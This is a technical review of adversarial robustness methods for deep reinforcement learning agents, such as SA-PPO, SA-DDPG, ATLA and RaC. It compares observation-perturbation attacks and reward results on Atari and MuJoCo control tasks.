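In a 2023 study, Korkmaz tested whether the robustness of these Atari agents extends to ordinary changes to the image, including brightness, contrast, rotation and compression. Unlike PGD perturbations, these changes don't depend on the agent's network, so an attacker needs no access to it, and they can also occur by accident. Agents trained with the SA penalty or with RADIAL lost more performance than agents trained without either method.

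All of these changes can easily go beyond one brightness level per pixel:

- Brightening the image by 5% of the full range changes pixels by about 13 levels.
- Raising the contrast by 10% around a middle gray of 128 moves a pixel at 228 up by 10 levels.
- Rotating an 84 × 84 image by one degree moves a point 40 pixels from the center by about 0.7 pixels. At the edge of a white object on a black background, that can change a pixel by well over 100 levels.

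The SA penalty doesn't protect against such changes, and its certificates don't apply to them, so the results don't contradict the proofs. Defenders of the method can fairly reply that it was never meant for rotated images.

But this reply explains only why robust training doesn't help, not why it makes things worse. The result for brightness is the most surprising, because making the whole image one level brighter is among the perturbations that SA-DQN trains against. An agent that barely reacts when the image is one level brighter may still react strongly when it is 13 levels brighter, since a larger change can activate neurons that were inactive before. It is unclear why this would happen more in robust agents than in ordinary ones.

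Zhang and colleagues noted in 2020 that agents trained in simulation often fail in the real world, partly because of sensing errors, and they expected a smoothness penalty like theirs to help. That is still plausible for small errors in each sensor reading. But a camera is likely to tilt or face different lighting, and Korkmaz's results suggest that an agent trained against tiny pixel changes could handle these changes less well than an ordinary one.

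## Results on MuJoCo control tasks

A simulated robot's motor commands vary continuously, so an adversary has to change them slightly, step after step, until the robot falls, rather than flip an action from "up" to "down" as in an Atari game. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* tests SA-PPO on Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid. An adversary can alter far more readings in Humanoid, which has 376, than in Hopper, which has 11, or Walker2d, which has 17.

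The robots earn reward for moving forward, plus a bonus for each step they stay upright. The bonus is 5 points for Humanoid and 1 point for the other two. An episode ends when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps. A Humanoid that stood still for a full episode would therefore score about 5,000, and a Hopper about 1,000.

The researchers trained SA-PPO with PPO settings that others had already tuned, so they only had to choose the penalty weight κ. They set the perturbation radius to 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.075 for the other two robots.

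### The five attacks

The simplest attack adds random noise to the observation within the allowed radius. The critic attack uses the value network that PPO trains alongside its policy, and shows the agent the observation within that radius that has the lowest estimated value. This value is a poor guide to which perturbations do harm, because it estimates how bad it would be to actually be in the perturbed state, and the action the agent takes in response may do no harm in the true state.

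The maximal action difference (MAD) attack searches for the perturbed observation that changes the policy's action distribution most. It uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) to maximize the same KL divergence that SA-PPO's penalty keeps small. When SA-PPO also uses SGLD to compute its penalty, it is in effect trained against this attack, so a good score under MAD mainly shows that the training worked as intended.

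The Robust Sarsa (RS) attack first learns what the agent's actions are worth. It records the agent's play and trains a new network Q(s, a) to minimize

Σ [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² + λ Σ max over â near a of [Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)]²

The first sum is the error of Sarsa, a standard method for estimating the value of a fixed policy's actions. The second sum penalizes a network whose estimate jumps when the action changes slightly, because its gradient would point the attack in a useless direction. The attack then searches for the perturbed observation ŝ that minimizes Q(s, π(ŝ)), the estimated value of taking the action π(ŝ) in the true state s.

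RS is the harder test because it accounts for an action's consequences. Suppose an adversary can raise a motor command by 0.3, which does no harm, or lower it by 0.1, which tips the robot over. MAD raises the command, while RS lowers it. SA-PPO's penalty at this state depends only on the larger shift, so training doesn't directly reduce the dangerous one.

On Walker2d, the MAD attack reduces plain PPO's reward by 3%, while the RS attack reduces it by 80%. Testing with MAD alone would therefore have made the undefended agent seem robust.

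The smoothness term in RS is also important. The attack reduces plain PPO's reward on Hopper to 779 with the term, but only to 2,757 without it. On Humanoid, however, the attack is stronger without the term, reducing PPO's reward to 716 rather than 1,036. The last attack combines RS and MAD in a weighted sum.

### Scores of SA-PPO in 2020

The table gives average rewards over 50 episodes.

| Task and agent | No attack | MAD | RS | Lowest of the five attacks |
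|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hopper**, PPO | 3,167.6 | 1,505.2 | 779.4 | 733.8 |
| SA-PPO, gradient search | 3,523.1 | 2,996.6 | 1,403.3 | 1,403.3 |
| SA-PPO, bounds | 3,704.1 | 3,443.1 | 1,235.8 | 1,224.2 |
| **Walker2d**, PPO | 4,619.5 | 4,469.1 | 913.7 | 913.7 |
| SA-PPO, gradient search | 4,911.8 | 4,755.7 | 2,605.6 | 2,468.4 |
| SA-PPO, bounds | 4,486.6 | 4,343.4 | 2,168.2 | 2,076.1 |
| **Humanoid**, PPO | 5,270.6 | 1,140.3 | 1,036.0 | 884.1 |
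| SA-PPO, gradient search | 6,624.0 | 6,586.4 | 6,200.5 | 6,073.8 |
| SA-PPO, bounds | 6,400.6 | 6,379.5 | 4,707.2 | 4,690.3 |

SA-PPO trained with gradient search keeps 92% of its reward on Humanoid under the strongest attack, 50% on Walker2d and 40% on Hopper. Plain PPO keeps between 17% and 23%. The improvement on Hopper is the least impressive, because the 1,403 points SA-PPO earns under attack are not much more than a Hopper could earn by standing still.

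Each row describes a single agent, so to check that the results weren't due to luck, the researchers trained at least 15 agents per setting with PPO and SA-PPO and attacked all of them. Under the strongest attack, SA-PPO's median and quartiles were higher than PPO's on all three robots. SA-PPO also did better than PPO when they varied the perturbation radius.

PPO agents trained under the critic attack barely learned to move. When tested on Hopper without an attack, those attacked during half of their training scored 174, and those attacked throughout scored 6.

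### The higher reward on Humanoid

SA-PPO outscores PPO on Humanoid even without an attack, by 1,353 points when trained with gradient search and by 1,130 when trained with bounds. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a robust objective can also help in ordinary training.

This result depends heavily on tuning. Plain PPO scored only about 2,000 on Humanoid with the published settings, but about 5,000 after the researchers searched for better ones and chose lower learning rates. SA-PPO scored about the same with both sets of settings. The retuning was fair to the baseline, since SA-PPO's advantage would otherwise have looked more than three times as large. But PPO might gain still more from another search. SA-PPO also had an extra setting to tune, the penalty weight κ.

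A few falls probably account for part of the gap between PPO and SA-PPO. Without an attack, PPO's reward averages 5,271, with a standard deviation of 1,074 between episodes. Under random noise, the average is 5,648 and the standard deviation is only 87. Noise is unlikely to have made the agent better, so the episodes without it may include some that ended early. Without those falls, SA-PPO with gradient search would still lead by about 1,000 points. Luck in training is unlikely to explain that lead, because SA-PPO also led on Humanoid across the repeated runs.

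### SA-DDPG

The SA-DDPG experiments cover five tasks: Hopper, Walker2d, Ant (a four-legged robot), InvertedPendulum (a pole balanced on a cart) and Reacher (an arm that moves its tip to a target). The researchers trained 11 agents per setting and reported the one with the median reward under the strongest attack. Each cell gives the reward without an attack, then the lowest reward under the same five attacks.

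| Task and radius | DDPG | SA-DDPG, gradient search | SA-DDPG, bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 0.2 | 1,487 / 142 | 2,186 / 2,007 | 2,254 / 1,820 |
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,302 / 606 | 3,068 / 1,609 | 3,128 / 1,202 |
| InvertedPendulum, 0.3 | 1,000 / 92 | 1,000 / 423 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Reacher, 1.5 | −4.4 / −27.9 | −5.4 / −12.1 | −5.2 / −12.4 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 1,870 / 790 | 3,318 / 1,210 | 4,540 / 1,986 |

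Both versions of SA-DDPG improve the reward under attack on every task. Without an attack, they score much higher than DDPG on Ant and Walker2d and slightly lower on Hopper and Reacher. The DDPG baseline is weak on Walker2d, where plain PPO's reward is more than twice as high.

### Gradient search against bounds

SA-PPO resisted attacks better on all three robots when trained with gradient search than when trained on bounds, the opposite of SA-DQN's result on Atari. The difference was largest on Humanoid, at almost 1,400 points.

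One possible reason is that SA-PPO's KL penalty has no floor like that of SA-DQN's hinge loss, which stops falling once the bounds guarantee a large enough action margin. From then on, loose bounds add nothing to SA-DQN's loss. In SA-PPO, any looseness in the bounds pushes the policy to react less to its observations than it needs to. The looseness can also grow with the number of motors, and Humanoid has 17 compared with Hopper's three.

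Gradient search is also easier on MuJoCo tasks than on Atari. Observations contain at most a few hundred readings and the network is small, while an Atari frame has 7,056 pixels and passes through a much larger network. A guaranteed bound adds little if the search rarely misses the worst observation.

The results under the MAD attack suggest that the bounds worked as intended. Agents trained with bounds keep 93% of their reward on Hopper, compared with 85% for agents trained with gradient search, and the two versions are about equal on the other robots. The agents trained with bounds fall behind only under the RS attack. A policy that reacts less to its observations may also be slower to correct the robot's posture after RS has started to tip it over, though no experiment has tested this.

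The SA-DDPG results suggest that neither version is better in general. Under attack, gradient search does better on Ant and Hopper, bounds do better on InvertedPendulum and Walker2d, and Reacher is nearly a tie. Each SA-DDPG agent is the median of 11 runs, so these results are better evidence than those from the single SA-PPO agents.

### Certified limits on the action distribution

For the SA-PPO agents trained using bounds, the researchers also computed a guaranteed upper limit on the KL divergence between the action distribution at the true observation and the one at any allowed perturbed observation. The table gives the average limit.

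| | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 32.16 | 31.56 | 925,140 |
| SA-PPO, bounds | 0.1232 | 0.0983 | 3.529 |

The limits for SA-PPO are about 260 times lower than those for PPO on Hopper, 320 times lower on Walker2d and 260,000 times lower on Humanoid. Using CROWN for PPO and the looser IBP bounds for SA-PPO doesn't exaggerate this difference, but PPO's high limits may still be partly due to loose bounds.

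The limit for Hopper, a KL divergence of 0.1232, corresponds to a shift in the mean action of about half a standard deviation. With γ = 0.99, this limit is about 600 times too high for Theorem 5 to give a useful bound on the loss of return. On Humanoid, the certified limit implies, by Pinsker's inequality, a total variation distance of at most 1.33, which is no restriction because the distance can't exceed 1.

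SA-DDPG shows even more clearly that a certified bound on actions may be a poor guide to reward. On Hopper, the whole action is certified to change by at most 0.05 on average, where each motor command can range from −1 to 1, yet RS and MAD together still reduce the agent's reward by 62%. On InvertedPendulum, the certified limit is 0.787, but none of the attacks reduces the agent's reward. Hopper can fall after a few small errors, while the cart in InvertedPendulum apparently has time to correct large ones. The InvertedPendulum limit may also be loose.

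### An adversary that learns

MAD and RS choose each perturbation separately. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) instead trains the adversary as a reinforcement learning agent, as the 2020 theory had suggested. The adversary's network takes the true state as input and outputs a change to every reading, which the attack then clips to the allowed radius. The attacker can train this adversary just by running the agent under attack and observing what happens, without access to that agent's weights or gradients.

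The researchers trained this adversary with PPO on four robots, with a radius of 0.15 for Ant and HalfCheetah and the earlier radii for the other two:

| Task and agent | No attack | RS | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hopper**, PPO | 3,167 | 794 | 636 |
| SA-PPO | 3,705 | 1,130 | 1,076 |
| **Walker2d**, PPO | 4,472 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| SA-PPO | 4,487 | 3,808 | 2,908 |
| **Ant**, PPO | 5,687 | 268 | −872 |
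| SA-PPO | 4,292 | 3,412 | 2,511 |
| **HalfCheetah**, PPO | 7,117 | 489 | −660 |
| SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,283 | 3,028 |

The learned adversary does more damage than RS in every row. On Ant and HalfCheetah, RS makes the plain PPO agents more or less stop, while the learned adversary makes them run backwards.

SA-PPO is still much more robust than PPO on these two robots, but it gets less reward when there is no attack. Its reward on HalfCheetah is then about half of PPO's, so its average reward is higher only if an adversary attacks at least about half of the episodes. The benefit SA-PPO had on Humanoid in ordinary training therefore does not extend to every robot.

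The Walker2d scores don't match those in the 2020 paper. SA-PPO's reward without an attack is the same to the nearest point, but its reward under the RS attack is 3,808 instead of 2,168. Random noise also seems to raise its reward from 4,487 to 4,867, and the standard deviation between episodes is only 39, so chance can't explain the increase. The figures may come from different agents, and scores from the two papers shouldn't be compared directly.

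Zhang and colleagues then used the learned adversary for training in a method named ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), which updates the agent and the adversary in turn. One version gives the agent an LSTM, a network that remembers earlier observations. Memory can help the agent distinguish two states that the adversary has made look the same, because the adversary may not be able to make all the observations leading up to them look the same too.

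In a small grid example, the agent must reach a target and avoid traps, and the adversary can show it a neighboring cell instead of the true one. A policy that is optimal without an attack repeatedly walks into a trap under this attack, even though it uses an exact table and no neural network. The SA penalty can't fix this kind of weakness, because it only smooths the network. A controller with eight memory states gets close to the full reward.

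The next table gives the lowest reward under six kinds of attack, for the median of 21 agents per method:

| | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 1,076 | 2,908 | 2,511 | 3,028 |
| ATLA, no memory | 976 | 2,213 | 33 | 2,170 |
| ATLA with LSTM | 1,224 | 3,219 | 716 | 2,485 |
| ATLA with LSTM and SA penalty | 1,772 | 3,239 | 3,765 | 4,806 |

SA-PPO outperforms ATLA without memory on Hopper and Walker2d in the researchers' own results, although they write the opposite. Memory helps on every robot, and adding the SA penalty helps most on Ant, where the adversary has 111 readings to alter. On Hopper, the researchers also tried to match ATLA by raising SA-PPO's penalty weight, κ, but no weight was enough, and at κ = 1 the agent scored only 1,436 even without an attack.

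In these experiments, the new agents trained under the critic attack earned 2,755 on Hopper and 4,058 on Walker2d without an attack, so this training does not always cause the collapse seen in 2020. They were still less robust than plain PPO, earning 291 and 733 under the strongest attack.

### 2,328 attackers per agent

A learned attack is only as good as its training, and a failed attack looks just like a robust agent. Andam and colleagues dealt with this in 2026 by training a great many attackers. They compared eight methods on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, training every agent for 2 million steps with the same small network. For each method and robot, they then used 2,328 attackers from three families:

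- 432 RS attackers.
- 600 attackers of the kind introduced in 2021, which they refer to as SA-RL.
- 1,296 PA-AD attackers. PA-AD learns in which direction to push the agent's action, and a gradient search finds an observation that pushes it there.

The attackers cover 776 combinations of settings, with three random seeds each. Earlier studies used between 30 and 216 attackers. The SA-RL and PA-AD attackers trained for 2 million steps, as long as the agents did, and each attack ran for 1,000 episodes. Attacking one method on one robot took about 1,382 CPU-hours, and the whole evaluation took about 33,000.

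RS was an effective test. It produced the lowest score in 13 of the 24 combinations of method and robot, compared with eight for SA-RL and three for PA-AD, although it used the fewest attackers and about a fifth of PA-AD's computing time. But no single family of attacks would have been enough. RaC-Mono on Walker2d scored 2,667 under RS and 3,108 under SA-RL, but only 1,603 under PA-AD.

The table gives the reward without an attack, then the lowest reward across the three families. "SA" means PPO with the SA penalty, and the RaC methods adjust the penalty weight during training.

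| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 | 2.19 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 | 2.50 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 | 2.40 |
| RADIAL + SA | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 | 2.53 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 | 3.01 |
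| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 | 2.49 |
| WocaR-RL + SA | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 | 2.76 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 | 3.21 |

The SA penalty on its own fails on Walker2d, where the reward falls from 6,129 to 401. Adding the penalty to RADIAL or WocaR-RL raises its lowest score in every case. On Walker2d, RADIAL's lowest score rises from 543 to 3,977 and WocaR-RL's from 185 to 4,444. The gains on Hopper are much smaller, at 195 points for RADIAL and 555 for WocaR-RL. When there is no attack, the penalty lowers WocaR-RL's reward on all three robots, while it raises RADIAL's on HalfCheetah and Walker2d and lowers it on Hopper.

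The failure on Walker2d may be due more to the penalty's low weight than to its form. Andam and colleagues tried weights of at most 0.1, and they first selected agents by their reward without an attack, which favors weak penalties. The SA agent's reward of 6,129 is among the highest in the table, which is consistent with the penalty having hardly constrained it.

### What the learned weight adds

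Adjusting the weight during training, as RaC-SA does, raises SA's lowest score by about 1,000 points on HalfCheetah and 3,500 on Walker2d. On Hopper, the two methods' scores under attack differ by only 55 points, which is negligible next to standard deviations of 700 to 900. RaC-SA also earns 1,280 points less than SA without an attack, so the fixed weight is the better choice for Hopper.

On both Hopper and Walker2d, RaC-Radial's lowest score is higher than that of any other method. On HalfCheetah, it does worse under attack than plain RADIAL, which scores much lower without an attack but loses less than 1% of its reward when attacked. RaC-Mono beats plain WocaR-RL on every task, but WocaR-RL with a fixed SA penalty scores almost three times as high on Walker2d.

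The RaC methods that use a tolerance η still need a value for it. These are the scores under RS:

| Method and task | η = 10% | η = 20% | η = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaC-SA, HalfCheetah | 4,476 | 4,435 | 4,802 |
| RaC-SA, Hopper | 1,057 | 1,226 | 610 |
| RaC-SA, Walker2d | 4,858 | 4,564 | 1,679 |
| RaC-Radial, HalfCheetah | 888 | 4,680 | 3,769 |
| RaC-Radial, Hopper | 1,396 | 1,526 | 1,151 |
| RaC-Radial, Walker2d | 4,849 | 4,783 | 3,599 |

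Andam and colleagues find η = 20% the most consistent choice. The main results use the best value of η for each robot, which makes the RaC methods look slightly better. With η = 20% throughout, RaC-SA would still score far higher than SA under RS on Walker2d, 4,564 to 803.

The results vary surprisingly widely with η. In the earlier example of a RaC-SA agent with an estimated gap of 1,000 and a return of 300, the weight reaches its cap after 11 updates with a tolerance of 10% and after 12 with 50%, so training would be almost identical. If real runs are similar, most of the variation in the table, including RaC-Radial's drop to 888 on HalfCheetah, comes from chance differences between runs.

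The extra training time is small for RaC-Radial too, which takes 29 minutes longer than RADIAL with a fixed SA penalty.

### One agent per method

With all these attackers, the evaluation gives a good idea of how robust each reported agent is, but a much poorer idea of how robust the methods are, because each entry describes a single agent. Andam and colleagues trained agents with many settings and three random seeds, kept those that did well without an attack, and discarded the ones that did badly against 40 RS attackers. They ran the full evaluation on the rest and reported the best. The 2021 experiments instead reported the median of 21 agents, which shows what to expect from training one agent.

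Choosing the best agent also favors methods with more settings to try, and the search for RaC-SA covered many more combinations than the search for SA.

The scores are interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the episodes. This can exaggerate differences when results vary a lot, as they do on Walker2d. The SA agent's score there is 401 with a standard deviation of 2,097, which could happen if it scored 400 in 80% of its episodes and 5,600 in the rest, for an ordinary mean of 1,440. RaC-SA's score is 3,866 with a standard deviation of 1,335, which could happen if it fell at once in 14% of its episodes and scored 3,866 in the others, for an ordinary mean of about 3,325. The agents' ordinary means would then differ by about 1,900 points, compared with 3,465 for their interquartile means.

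The comparison also has no plain PPO agent, so it shows how the robust training methods rank against one another, but not whether the SA penalty alone made the Walker2d agent harder to attack than ordinary training would have.
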